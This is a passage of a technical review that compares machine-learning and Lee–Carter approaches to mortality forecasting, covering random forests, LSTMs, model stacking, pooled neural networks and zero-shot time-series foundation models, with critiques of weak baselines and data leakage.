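Levantesi and Pizzorusso (2019), in *Application of Machine Learning to Mortality Modeling and Forecasting*, begin with an ordinary Lee–Carter fit. For each combination of sex, age and year, they divide the actual number of deaths by the number the model gives. A ratio of 1.2 means there were 20 percent more deaths than the model gives.

They then train decision trees to predict this ratio from sex, age, year and year of birth. A tree divides the data with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the age is below 35 and whether the year is after 1985. The training algorithm picks the questions that make the ratios within each group as similar as possible, and the tree predicts the average ratio of each group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees (200 here), each trained on a random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds small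 trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it.

Decision trees cannot extend a trend. If a tree's last split by year is at 1995, 2030 falls in the same group as 2000. Levantesi and Pizzorusso therefore fit a second Lee–Carter model to the predicted ratios and project its index as a random walk with drift. They then multiply the projected ratio by the original forecast to get the corrected death rate.

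They tested the method on Italian death rates at ages 0 to 100 from 2001 to 2014, with data starting in either 1915 or 1960. The table gives the errors they report.

| Method and first year of data | Log death rates, men | Log death rates, women | Death rates, men | Death rates, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter, 1915 | 0.0290 | 0.0195 | 0.728 | 0.773 |
| With random forest, 1915 | 0.0083 | 0.0044 | 0.362 | 0.153 |
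| Lee–Carter, 1960 | 0.0309 | 0.0183 | 0.330 | 0.184 |
| With random forest, 1960 | 0.0100 | 0.0066 | 0.310 | 0.176 |

These numbers cannot be in the units the paper's formulas imply, because a typical error of 0.73 would exceed the death rate at almost any age. Only comparisons between them are useful, and even those are uncertain. If the figures for log death rates are really squared errors, the 71 percent reduction for men in the first two rows means the typical error fell by slightly less than half.

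Errors in the death rates themselves come mostly from old ages, where the rates are high. On this measure, starting the data in 1960 removed more than half of the Lee–Carter error, and the random forest then removed only another 4 to 6 percent. Errors in log death rates give more weight to young ages. On that measure, the later start made little difference, but the random forest cut the reported error by about two-thirds.

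That second gain may not require machine learning. With data from 1960, the projected correction stayed almost constant over time, so it mainly multiplied the forecast at each age by a fixed number. The Lee–Miller variant does nearly the same thing by starting from observed death rates. Suppose the death rate at age 30 is 0.0012 in the jump-off year, but the model's fitted rate is 0.0010 and its forecast for ten years later is 0.0008. A forest that estimates the ratio of observed to fitted rates as 1.2 raises the forecast to 0.00096. Lee–Miller starts from 0.0012, applies the model's 20 percent decline and also gets 0.00096.

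One advantage of the forest is that it averages over neighboring ages and years, so it reacts less to an unusual final year. But Levantesi and Pizzorusso did not compare it with a Lee–Carter version that starts from observed rates, so the size of this advantage is unknown. They also evaluated only death rates in one country from one jump-off year.

Debón, Haberman and Piscopo (2025), in *A holistic approach to interpretable modelling and forecasting of human mortality*, applied a similar correction to Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom together. They fitted four models to mortality at ages 21 to 100 in 1971–2000 and forecast the probabilities of dying at those ages in 2001–2020. In all four models, the countries share one time index. The simplest, the additive model, raises or lowers each country's mortality by a fixed amount on a log-odds scale. The most flexible, a version of Li–Lee, gives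 each country its own average age pattern and speed of change. They then used a random forest to predict each model's errors from age, year and country, and added these predictions to the forecasts.

| Model | Root mean square error (deaths per 1,000), alone | With forest | Average percentage error, alone | With forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, women | 5.36 | 4.15 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Additive, men | 6.40 | 5.04 | 30.7 | 22.6 |
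| Flexible Li–Lee, women | 4.48 | 4.45 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexible Li–Lee, men | 5.08 | 5.05 | 31.2 | 22.4 |

The forest reduced the root mean square error by more than a fifth for the additive model but by less than 1 percent for the flexible one. Percentage errors, which count a 30-year-old's risk as heavily as a 90-year-old's, fell by about a quarter or more for both. As in the Italian results, the correction helps most at ages when few people die and adds little at old ages if the demographic model is already good.

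This correction also mainly fixes error at the forecast's starting point. Debón and colleagues do not project the forest's predictions forward, so the correction for every year after 2000 is the same as for 2000. They tested the four models again over ten four-year periods from 1981 to 2020, but without the forest, so the evidence for the forest comes from one jump-off year. They scored probabilities of dying instead of life expectancy because actuaries use those probabilities directly.

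A random forest given only age, year and country has little information that the demographic model lacks, but new inputs could add more. *A brief review of deep learning methods in mortality forecasting* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Robben and colleagues that first estimates the normal seasonal pattern of deaths, then explains the remaining spikes with boosted trees that take unusual weather and pollution as inputs. This model, like the weather model of Min and colleagues, suits short-term forecasts better than pension planning.

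### A neural network for the time index

Other researchers keep the Lee–Carter age pattern and replace the random walk that projects k_t with a neural network. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the errors on past data. A recurrent network processes a series one year at a time and carries forward a set of numbers that summarizes the earlier years.

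In a basic recurrent network, information from distant years tends to fade. Most of this research therefore uses a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which has a separate memory controlled by gates. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the latest data and its previous output. One gate sets how much of the old memory remains, another sets how much new information enters, and a third sets how much the memory affects the output. If the old memory is 0.8, the new information is −0.6 and the first two gates are both 0.5, the new memory is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.1.

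Nigri, Levantesi and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Learning Integrated Lee–Carter Model*, used an LSTM to forecast k_t for men and women in Australia, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. They trained it on the first 80 percent of each series and tested it on the rest (2001 to 2016 for the US). They compared it with the best model an automatic procedure could find in the ARIMA family of time-series models, which includes the random walk. The LSTM had a smaller mean absolute error in all 12 populations. The error fell from 8.4 to 2.3 for American men, from 55.4 to 4.6 for Italian men, and only from 8.0 to 6.6 for Danish women.

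The network behind these seemingly enormous gains was much simpler than its name implies. Nigri and colleagues gave it only one earlier value at a time, so its long memory had little to store. In effect, it learned a curve relating each year's index to the next year's. Such a curve can represent an accelerating decline, which a random walk with constant drift cannot.

Suppose k_t fell from 50 to −50 over 81 years, with each value equal to 1.02 times the previous one minus 1.5, so that the annual decline grew from 0.5 to about 2.5. A random walk with drift fitted to the whole series continues the average decline and reaches −75 after another 20 years, while a network that has learned the curve reaches −111. If the decline does keep accelerating, the network's forecast will be much more accurate. Fitting the random walk only to the last 20 years would bring its forecast to −91 and close almost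 half of the gap.

Over longer horizons, the same curve becomes implausible. At an age where b_x = 0.02, the death rate falls to 1.5 percent of its starting level after 50 years, compared with 29 percent under the random walk fitted to the whole series. Nigri and colleagues note that their model gives a more optimistic outlook for mortality than ARIMA. This optimism suited the test periods, in which mortality fell quickly and which ended in 2014 or 2016, before the recent slowdown could affect the results much.

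The baseline was also weak, because Nigri and colleagues fitted it to each country's whole history up to the test period, starting in 1872 for Italy and 1835 for Denmark. Some information from the test years leaked into training, because they estimated a_x, b_x and k_t from all the years before splitting the k_t series in two. Both methods benefited, so the leakage does not clearly favor the LSTM, but it makes the test easier than a real forecast. Nearly all the scores are for k_t, whose scale is arbitrary. For life expectancy, Nigri and colleagues show results only for Australian men, for whom the LSTM's forecast almost matched the outcome.

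A later US comparison was less favorable. According to Zheng and colleagues, Chen and Khaliq (2023) found that an LSTM and two related networks performed about as well as Lee–Carter.

### Learning from a few dozen numbers

An LSTM with ten units and one input has nearly 500 weights, while a random walk with drift has only two parameters, the drift and the size of its shocks. The US series that Nigri and colleagues used for training has 68 yearly values, which give 67 pairs of consecutive years. With so many weights and so few data, a network can overfit, learning chance fluctuations in past data as if they were lasting patterns. It then fits the past closely but forecasts poorly.

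To guard against overfitting, researchers usually set aside part of the training data and choose the network that predicts it best. In *A Neural Approach to Improve the Lee-Carter Mortality Density Forecasts*, Marino, Levantesi and Nigri set aside the last fifth of the training period. When the data ran from 1960 to 2000, this was only about eight years, so a network could easily do best by luck. They conclude that an LSTM needs at least 40 yearly observations. South Korea's series in the Human Mortality Database starts in 2003 and will not have that many until 2042.

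They tested forecasts for 2001–2018 with two starting years for the data. The table gives the root mean square errors in k_t.

| Population | ARIMA, from 1950 | LSTM, from 1950 | ARIMA, from 1960 | LSTM, from 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, men | 9.5 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Australia, women | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Japan, men | 3.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Japan, women | 10.1 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
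| Spain, men | 14.0 | 8.6 | 13.1 | 10.0 |
| Spain, women | 6.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

This is better evidence for the LSTM than the 2019 study, because the LSTM outperformed the baseline in all six populations, even when the baseline also used a recent, fairly steady period. But the method can be fragile. For Japanese women, adding ten years of older data tripled the network's error and hardly changed ARIMA's. Marino and colleagues recommend starting in 1960, but they chose that year after seeing the outcomes. As in the earlier study, they estimated the Lee–Carter parameters from data that included the test years.

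A smaller error in k_t does not guarantee more accurate forecasts of death rates at the ages that matter most for life expectancy. Marino and colleagues also report errors in log death rates at three ages, for the same 12 combinations of population and starting year. The LSTM was more accurate in 11 of them at age 65, but in only 5 at age 85. Far more people in these countries die around 85 than around 65, so the LSTM probably improved forecasts of life expectancy much less than forecasts of k_t, though the paper does not report errors in life expectancy.

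Marino and colleagues also produced prediction intervals, which the 2019 model lacked. They created 1,000 artificial versions of the training data, retrained the network on each and combined the spread of the forecasts with the remaining random variation. The resulting 95 percent intervals contained every value of k_t in 11 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for ARIMA. This is partly because the LSTM's intervals were wider. For Spanish women with data from 1950, the LSTM's interval was almost three times as wide as ARIMA's. Twelve cases, each a single series of 18 consecutive years, are also too few to judge whether the intervals have the right coverage.

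Another way to limit overfitting is to give the network an easier task. Zheng and colleagues describe how Lindholm and Palmborg (2022) first fitted a Lee–Carter trend, then trained an LSTM only on the deviations from it. Because there were few years of data, Lindholm and Palmborg split the population rather than the years, training the network on some people and checking it on others. This check can detect whether the network has learned chance variation in deaths, but not whether it relies on a trend that is about to end, because both groups live through the same years. The method performed as well as the random walk where trends were linear and better where they were not.

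### Recent networks

More recent studies concentrate on uncertainty. In *Neural network Lee–Carter model and the actuarial relevance of longevity risk assessment*, Apicella, La Rocca and colleagues (2025) keep the Lee–Carter parameters but forecast with a network that uses earlier values of the series and outside variables. In *Mortality research and forecasting*, Myrskylä (2025) describes it as a network for the linear drift. Resampling the data gives a distribution of forecasts. Apicella and colleagues report less bias than with linear models and uncertainty that grows more smoothly over the life of an annuity, so an insurer needs less capital in case its customers live longer than expected. But if the forecast intervals are too narrow, the insurer will underestimate its risk and may hold too little capital.

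*Evaluating Forecast Distributions in Neural Network Lee-Carter Type Model for Mortality Rate* (La Rocca, Perna and Sibillo, 2024) had earlier reported a significant improvement on Italian data with a simpler network. *Downside Risk Assessment* (Apicella, 2026) used Swedish data to price the risk of underestimating longevity and found that the estimate was sensitive to the choice between a network and ARIMA. An interval from either model does not include the uncertainty about which model to use.

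Another kind of network needs less data. It forecasts by averaging what followed similar past periods, giving the closest matches the most weight. In *Automatic Long-Term Forecasting of Mortality Rates with Generalized Regression Neural Networks*, La Rocca, Perna and Sibillo (2025) found that it usually beat a nearest-neighbor method, which works in much the same way. A random walk would have been a more useful baseline. They also found that it was generally better to forecast all future years at once than to feed each forecast back into the network to get the next.

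The Li–Lee model is harder to outperform than Lee–Carter. The newest attempt, *Neural-Actuarial Longevity Forecasting* (Rindori, 2026), argues that the departures of Sweden and West Germany from the common trend persist, contrary to the Li–Lee assumption that such departures fade with time. Its alternative combines LSTMs with a correction for their average bias. On data withheld from training, this method outperformed the established models only in some cases, and Rindori presents it as a check on them, not a replacement.

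All the networks that use only past values of k_t may miss the next change in trend, because its causes may not have affected mortality yet. Myrskylä points out that much of the machine-learning work leaves out real determinants of mortality, and suggests adding smoking. Smoking harms health only after a long delay, so today's smoking rates contain information about future deaths that today's death rates do not. Adding such determinants seems a more promising use of machine learning than fitting more flexible curves to the same short series.

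### Combining models with learned weights

Forecasters can also average the forecasts of several demographic models. In a method called stacking, machine learning is used to choose each model's weight in the average. Each model first makes forecasts from past jump-off years. An algorithm then finds the weights that would have given the smallest errors and applies them to the new forecasts.

In this imaginary example, two models forecast life expectancy ten years ahead. By 2000, the outcomes of the first three forecasts are known, and the combination that minimizes the squared errors gives model A a weight of 25 percent and model B a weight of 75 percent. The table gives errors in years.

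| Jump-off year | Model A | Model B | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | −1.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 1985 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1990 | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2000 | −0.2 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |

On the first three forecasts, the learned weights have a mean absolute error of 0.13 years, compared with 0.4 for both equal weights and model B alone. Then gains in life expectancy slow down. Model A, whose forecasts had always been too low, is now nearly right, but the learned weights favor model B and miss by a year. Equal weights do better because they do not depend on which model was more accurate in the earlier period.

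This happens often in practice, and forecasters call it the forecast combination puzzle. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) notes that equal weights frequently outperform sophisticated methods. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also treats simple averaging as a strong baseline, and describes how the weights can vary with the horizon. Varying them makes sense for mortality, because some models are better over five years and others over thirty. But six models and 15 horizons require 90 weights, and the past forecasts available to estimate them overlap heavily.

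A combination should also have to beat the best single model in it. In the backtest in Clark's *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)*, Hyndman–Ullah had a 17 percent smaller error than Lee–Carter without refitting, so a combination that improved on Lee–Carter by the same amount would be no better than switching to Hyndman–Ullah.

Nguyen (2026), in *Design a Reliable LLM-Integrated Interface for Mortality Forecasting*, tested combinations of six models, including Lee–Carter, on men aged 50 to 89 in England and Wales. The test followed a stacking method that Kessy and colleagues published in 2022, with jump-off years from 1990 to 2015 and horizons of up to 15 years. Stacking and the other combination methods had smaller squared errors in death rates than the individual models at nearly all horizons. Repeated jump-off years make this a stronger test than most of those above, but it covers only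 one sex in one population and does not measure errors in life expectancy. Several ways of combining the models did well, so the result supports combining models in general more than using learned weights.

Nguyen mainly wanted to make these methods usable without programming. A user types a request in ordinary English, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, converts it into settings such as the country, sex, ages, models and forecast horizon. A separate program checks the settings and fills in any that are missing. An existing statistical package, CoMoMo, then fits the models, calculates the weights and produces the forecast.

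The language model doesn't estimate death rates, so it can neither make the forecasts more accurate nor add invented numbers to the results. It can still misinterpret a request, and the package then calculates a forecast the user did not ask for. Nguyen used a small model that runs on a local computer and warns that such models are less reliable at producing settings in the required format. The system saves the settings with each forecast, so a user who asked for Swedish women can check that the results are not for men.

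## Machine learning in place of demographic models

Hybrid methods use the Lee–Carter model to describe how mortality varies with age and falls over time. Other researchers drop the Lee–Carter model and train an algorithm to forecast death rates directly. The algorithm must then learn from data that death rates at different ages move together and tend to fall by a steady percentage, a pattern Lee and Carter built into their equation. A single country has only about a hundred yearly observations, so researchers usually train one algorithm on many countries.

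### Pooling countries

Petneházi and Gáll (2019), in *Mortality rate forecasting*, trained a single LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, on death rates from 35 countries. The network takes 16 consecutive yearly death rates for one age in one country and predicts the next. A country with 80 years of training data supplies 64 such examples at each age, or 7,104 across 111 ages, whereas its k_t series would supply only 64. Thirty-five such countries supply almost 250,000 examples.

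These examples contain less information than the same number of independent examples would, because they overlap and because wars, epidemics and new treatments affect many countries in the same years.

Pooling also requires countries to resemble one another, and those in the Human Mortality Database largely do. Clark found a correlation of −0.92 between the yearly changes in the two most important of the five scores that describe a country's mortality. A country with high mortality therefore tends to repeat changes that other countries have already gone through. The leading countries have no such precedent, so Clark had to extend the common path beyond a life expectancy of about 78. He estimates that progress along this extension is about 40 percent slower than the recent pace in Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Spain and Italy.

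Small countries probably gain the most from pooling, because chance has a large effect on their death rates. *Calibrating the Lee-Carter and the Poisson Lee-Carter models via Neural Networks* (Scognamiglio, 2021) kept the Lee–Carter equation but used a neural network to estimate its parameters for all countries together. The estimates were smoother than those from fitting each country separately, especially for small populations, and the forecasts were more accurate.

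### Country, age and sex as inputs

In *A neural network extension of the Lee–Carter model to multiple populations* (2021), Ronald Richman and Mario Wüthrich replaced the Lee–Carter equation with a neural network that predicts the death rate for a given year, age, sex and country. The network has five intermediate layers, according to de Melo, Graziadei and Targino in *Actuarial Learning for Pension Fund Mortality Forecasting* (2025), and was trained on data from 1950 onward for all the countries in the Human Mortality Database.

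A network calculates with numbers, so it needs a numerical form for each country. Richman and Wüthrich used an embedding, a short list of numbers for each country that training adjusts along with the network's other weights. Suppose Sweden ends up with (0.8, −0.2), Norway with (0.7, −0.1) and Russia with (−0.9, 0.6). The network then produces similar forecasts for Sweden and Norway, and what it learns from one affects its forecasts for the other. Numbering the countries alphabetically would instead imply that Sweden is close to Switzerland and far from Norway. Age and sex can have embeddings too.

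The calendar year is harder to handle. Every forecast uses a year later than any in the training data, so the result depends on how the network's functions behave outside the range they were fitted on. If they flatten out, the forecast decline in mortality eventually stops. If they continue in a straight line, the decline continues in the same way. The Lee–Carter model makes a similar assumption, but it is explicit in the drift term.

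De Melo and colleagues also point out a small data leakage in Richman and Wüthrich's work, which rescaled the data using the highest and lowest values in the whole dataset, including the test years. These two numbers are unlikely to explain much of the network's accuracy, but the lowest value can indicate how far death rates will fall.

The network was more accurate than Lee–Carter and its variants for populations with similar trends, but Zheng and colleagues report that its accuracy fell where mortality patterns diverged. In *Mortality Forecasting via Multi-Task Neural Networks* (2025), De Mori and colleagues tried to solve this by sorting 17 populations into groups whose life expectancy had changed in similar ways. All the populations share the first layers of the network, and each group then has a layer of its own. The forecasts were more accurate than those of Lee–Carter and of a network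 without groups. But grouping populations by past similarity may not produce the groups that give the most accurate forecasts. Forecasters who use the Li–Lee model face the same problem when they choose which countries to pool.

Another design, the convolutional network, treats death rates as a grid of ages and years and passes small filters over it, much as image software does to detect edges. People born in the same year lie along a diagonal of this grid, so the filters can pick up a generation with unusually high mortality. Zheng and colleagues describe a test on 41 populations in which such a network outperformed traditional models, and another on 21 in which combining it with an LSTM gave the best long-term forecasts. They conclude that carefully calibrated networks can consistently beat Lee–Carter baselines. However, most of these networks produce no prediction intervals, and the comparison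 depends on which Lee–Carter baseline each researcher chose.

### A stronger baseline narrows the gap

Petneházi and Gáll's network forecasts each series only from its recent history, with no input for country or age. They tested it on the last ten years of data for each country.

Their percentage measure, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. If the forecast death rate is 0.0012 and the outcome is 0.0010, the error is 0.0002 / 0.0011, or 18 percent. The largest possible value is 200 percent.

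| Method | Root mean square error | Percentage error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 0.0115 | 24.9 | +0.0085 |
| Lee–Carter with three indices | 0.0078 | 17.3 | +0.0033 |
| LSTM, one per country | 0.0076 | 18.0 | +0.0027 |
| LSTM, all countries | 0.0058 | 15.8 | +0.0037 |
| LSTM, all countries, with separate data for men and women added | 0.0055 | 20.8 | +0.0026 |

Training on all countries improved both measures of accuracy. Adding separate data for men and women tripled the training set but increased the percentage errors, so the extra data did not clearly help.

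The Lee–Carter baseline was weak because Petneházi and Gáll left out the refitting of k_t for simplicity. When they used three indices instead of one, the gap to the all-country LSTM shrank by about two-thirds in root mean square error and by more than four-fifths in percentage error. That version of Lee–Carter was about as accurate as an LSTM trained on one country. Most of the network's apparent advantage therefore came from the simplicity of the baseline, and most of the rest came from pooling countries.

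They also found that the network had to be trained on the logarithms of death rates. An earlier version, trained on the rates themselves, had low squared errors but very high percentage errors. Death rates among the young are so low that even large percentage errors in them hardly affect the squared error, so training did little to correct them.

### Models pretrained on other data

Developers can also work around the shortage of mortality data by training models on other kinds of data. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on large collections of time series from fields such as weather, energy, retail and transport. These models can forecast a new series from its past values without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

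Chronos, from Amazon, works like a language model. It rounds each value in a series to one of a fixed set of levels, which serve as its words, and predicts the next level from the ones before it. TimesFM, from Google, divides the series into blocks of consecutive values and predicts one block at a time. For a longer forecast, it adds the predicted block to its input and predicts the next one.

Traffic and electricity data contain trends that continue, spikes that fade and random noise, and a model that handles these well might also handle death rates. But yearly death rates lack the seasonal patterns that such models exploit. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found the largest gains over traditional methods in series with seasons or other rich structure. For a US stock market fund, which has little of either, two of the leading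 models were no better than a random walk with drift one step ahead, with errors of 0.80 and 0.82 percent against 0.79. They beat the random walk 252 steps ahead, with errors of 8.3 and 8.6 percent against 9.7.

### Thirteen methods on fifty series

*Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates* (Petneházi, Gáll and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of these models on mortality. It compares 13 methods on the last 5, 10 and 20 years of 50 series from the Human Mortality Database, each with 111 ages. The table gives the median percentage error, calculated as in the 2019 study.

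| Method | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 7.7 | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Chronos, small | 7.8 | 12.6 | 22.9 |
| Chronos, tiny | 8.0 | 11.9 | 20.3 |
| Chronos, large | 8.1 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| LSTM | 9.2 | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| Lee–Carter with three indices | 9.6 | 13.0 | 18.5 |
| Chronos, small, with further training on mortality | 9.9 | 12.1 | 14.7 |
| Exponential smoothing | 10.9 | 13.9 | 19.4 |
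| TimesFM | 11.4 | 15.5 | 23.8 |
| ARIMA | 11.4 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Lee–Carter, k_t projected with ARIMA | 14.0 | 16.9 | 21.1 |
| Lee–Carter | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| Lee–Carter, k_t projected with Chronos | 14.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 |

The random forest was the most accurate model at every horizon. Chronos almost matched it over five years without training on mortality data. Its lead over Lee–Carter shrank at longer horizons, and over 20 years two of the three versions without this training were less accurate than Lee–Carter. Further training on mortality data made Chronos less accurate over five years but much more accurate over 20. TimesFM did poorly at every horizon.

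The random forest succeeds even though its decision trees cannot predict a value below the lowest in their training data. Pooling data from different ages largely removes this limitation. The forest predicts each death rate from the previous 16 years of rates, without using age. A rate of 0.05 may be a record low for 85-year-olds, but it is ordinary for people a few years younger, so the training data contain many similar histories and the rates that followed them.

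### Lee–Carter's starting error

Over five years, Lee–Carter's errors were especially large for the countries with the longest records, where the data should have helped most. Petneházi and colleagues fitted the model to each country's available history, which for Sweden begins in 1751. They mention none of the usual corrections, such as shortening the fitting period, refitting k_t or starting the forecast from observed death rates.

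Their own results suggest that the starting rates caused much of the error. The three versions with one index projected k_t in different ways, but their median errors over five years were almost the same, between 14.0 and 14.3 percent, so the projection method is unlikely to be the main problem. The gap between Lee–Carter and the random forest also barely grew, from 6.4 percentage points over five years to 7.1 over 20. An error in the trend would normally widen with time, whereas an error in the starting rates would be there from the beginning.

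Later variants of the Lee–Carter model might have matched the random forest. In the 2006 comparison by Booth and colleagues, these variants cut the error in log death rates by about half for men and by more for women. In the test by Petneházi and colleagues, the random forest's median error over ten years was 43 percent below Lee–Carter's. The two tests cover different countries and years, so these figures do not prove that a later variant would match the forest, but the test by Petneházi and colleagues does not rule it out.

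The other traditional methods may also have been at a disadvantage. Lee–Carter models use the logarithms of death rates, but the only other method for which Petneházi and colleagues mention taking logarithms is the LSTM. Suppose the death rate at age 10 fell from 0.0010 to 0.0002 over 40 years. A straight line through the rates themselves would reach zero ten years later. Petneházi and colleagues replaced impossible forecasts like this with 0.000001, which gives an error close to the maximum of 200 percent. This could explain why ARIMA had a mean error of 31 percent over five years but a median of 11 percent, and why its errors were so large at young ages.

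They also left out the simplest baseline, a forecast of no change. At an age where the death rate falls by 1.5 percent a year, this forecast has an average error of about 4.5 percent over five years, 8 percent over ten and 16 percent over 20. Chance variation would increase these errors, considerably in small countries. Even so, they are close enough to the errors in the table that some of the 13 methods might well have been less accurate than a forecast of no change, particularly over 20 years.

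### The possible leakage

Petneházi and colleagues acknowledge that data leakage may have helped the random forest, the LSTM and the retrained Chronos, the models they trained on mortality data. They excluded the last 20 years of each series from training, but the series end in different years. Ukraine's ends in 2013, so its test period begins in 1994, while the training data for Norway and Sweden run to 2003. A model could therefore learn from Swedish mortality in 2000 and then be tested on Ukrainian mortality in the same year.

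Leakage cannot explain the five-year results, because no training data go beyond 2003 and the earliest five-year test begins in 2004. In the ten-year tests, only the series for Māori and non-Māori New Zealanders, which end in 2008, overlap with the training period. In the 20-year tests almost all the series overlap with it, but mostly by one to four years. The random forest's lead over Lee–Carter was nearly as large over five years as over 20, so leakage probably contributed little to it.

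The results for Chronos also weaken the leakage objection. Without further training, Chronos used no mortality data from other countries, and according to its documentation, its developers did not use any either. It still beat every method except the random forest over five years, so leakage is a much less serious problem for this study than the weak Lee–Carter baseline.

Petneházi and colleagues found most differences between methods statistically significant, but these tests are weaker evidence than they seem because the 5,550 combinations of series and age are far from independent. Some populations appear twice, since the database has separate files for the total and civilian populations of France and of England and Wales. Petneházi and colleagues also used only one test period per horizon, and they note that earlier periods might have given different results.

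### From single ages to life expectancy

The median error gives every age the same weight, so an accurate forecast of the death rate at 108 counts as much as one at 78, although hardly anyone reaches 108. Of the 111 ages, 51 are 60 or older, and 16 of these are 95 or older, where the database's life tables contain values from a fitted curve. A small country may also have no deaths at age 10 in a given year, and any forecast above zero then has an error of 200 percent.

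Converting these scores into errors in life expectancy requires knowing whether the forecast death rates were too high or too low. If forecast US death rates were 14.1 percent too high at every age, forecast life expectancy would be about 1.7 years too low. If they were 7.7 percent too high, it would be about 0.9 years too low. But if the rates are too high at some ages and too low at others, the errors can cancel in life expectancy. Petneházi and colleagues do not report bias, so it is unclear whether the random forest forecasts life expectancy better than Lee–Carter. They note that traditional methods sometimes rivaled machine learning at older ages, which matter most for life expectancy in rich countries.

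Clark's flow field, which also pools countries, had a larger mean absolute error in life expectancy than even a weak version of Lee–Carter. This is only indirect evidence about random forests and neural networks, since the flow field is neither, but it is a good reason not to assume that better scores at single ages lead to better forecasts of life expectancy.

### A pension fund with eight years of data

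Pension funds often have much shorter records than countries. De Melo and colleagues studied a group of Brazilian pension funds whose members had death rates averaging 68 percent of the national rates. They used data from 2012 to 2019 for ages 30 to 95 and forecast each year from 2016 to 2019 one year ahead. The table shows five of their 13 methods.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error |
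|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 0.0065 | 0.0157 |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.0065 | 0.0148 |
| Random forest | 0.0068 | 0.0159 |
| Simple neural network | 0.0069 | 0.0138 |
| Single decision tree | 0.0104 | 0.0190 |

Lee–Carter and CatBoost tied on mean absolute error, and the simple neural network had the lowest root mean square error. De Melo and colleagues trained that network to minimize squared errors and their LSTMs to minimize absolute errors. Two of the three LSTMs had slightly smaller absolute errors than the simple network, and all three had larger squared errors, so part of the ranking reflects which error each model was trained to minimize.

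Chance also limits how accurate any method can be here. If 200 members are aged 90 and each has a 15 percent chance of dying within the year, about 30 will die, but the number will typically vary by about five. That variation alone changes the death rate by 0.025, far more than the differences between most of the methods.

De Melo and colleagues chose the simple network for their practical calculations, partly because its death rates rise smoothly with age. The tree-based methods produced jagged curves, which would give pensioners of neighboring ages oddly different annuity prices. The network forecasts a remaining life expectancy for 60-year-old men of 24.9 years in 2022 and 25.6 in 2026. The test used a one-year forecast, which hardly depends on the trend, so it gives little support even for this short projection.

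### Weekly deaths and the weather

Machine learning has a clearer advantage when it has information that the demographic model lacks. *Climate-Driven Mortality Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (So, Barigou and Robben, 2026) uses weekly death rates for people aged 65 and over in 21 French regions. A weekly version of Lee–Carter models the trend and seasonal pattern, so the method is strictly a hybrid. Neural networks then use temperature, humidity, rain and wind over four weeks to predict the remaining deviations. One network also uses the weather in neighboring regions.

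The researchers trained the models on data from 1990–2014 and tested them on 2015–2019. The two new networks each had a mean squared error about 24 percent lower than the Lee–Carter baseline's, or a typical error about 13 percent smaller. An older network that ignored age improved on the baseline by only 2 percent. The baseline was better than most because it estimated its trend only from the years since the last detected break.

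About four-fifths of the better network's improvement came from people aged 90 and over, whose death rates are highest and rise most in winter. The new networks reproduced a sharp peak in early 2017 that the baseline missed. For this age group, they predicted many more deaths when the weekly mean temperature fell below about 5°C, but almost no increase in warm weather.

These networks used the actual weather, including that of the week they were predicting, so the test overstates how accurate their forecasts would be in practice. Cold and warm weeks also partly offset each other within a year, so a large gain in weekly accuracy may make forecasts of annual life expectancy only slightly more accurate.

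The networks' apparent advantage is even greater for prediction intervals, but the intervals being compared covered different sources of uncertainty. Intervals meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes contained 39 percent for the baseline and 90 to 92 percent for the two new networks. The baseline's intervals included only uncertainty about its parameters and the trend, while the networks' also included ordinary week-to-week variation. Adding that variation to the baseline would have widened its intervals.

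### The pandemic years

Most machine-learning studies leave out the pandemic years. The French test stops in 2019, and de Melo and colleagues excluded 2020 and 2021 from their comparison. They did use their network to estimate what would have happened without COVID-19, and found about 0.5 percent fewer men over 60 alive in the funds than it had predicted.

The study by Petneházi and colleagues is the main exception. Of its 50 series, 37 continue into 2020 or later, and for the United States the five-year test covers 2018 to 2022. All of these five-year forecasts start before the pandemic, and none of the methods had information that could have predicted it. Scoring forecasts on pandemic years can make the wrong method look better. If a pandemic raises death rates 15 percent above their trend, a forecast 10 percent above the trend looks more accurate than one that matched the trend exactly.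 Petneházi and colleagues do not score the pandemic years separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A more useful test would start the forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the usual Lee–Carter forecast would treat the high death rates as permanent. A pooled model might do better, because its training data include the 1918 influenza and two world wars, after which death rates quickly fell back. But it might also wrongly predict a quick recovery from a lasting rise in death rates, such as the one in Russia after 1990.

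In *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries*, Shang and Haberman (2025) test statistical methods rather than machine learning, but their design could settle the question. They move the jump-off year forward through the last 20 years of data in 24 countries. All but one of the series continue into the pandemic, so some forecasts start before it and others during it. Running the random forest, Chronos and a repaired Lee–Carter model through the same design, with separate scores for forecasts that start in 2020 and 2021, would show how a shock in the latest data affects each model's forecasts.

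### Newer pretrained models

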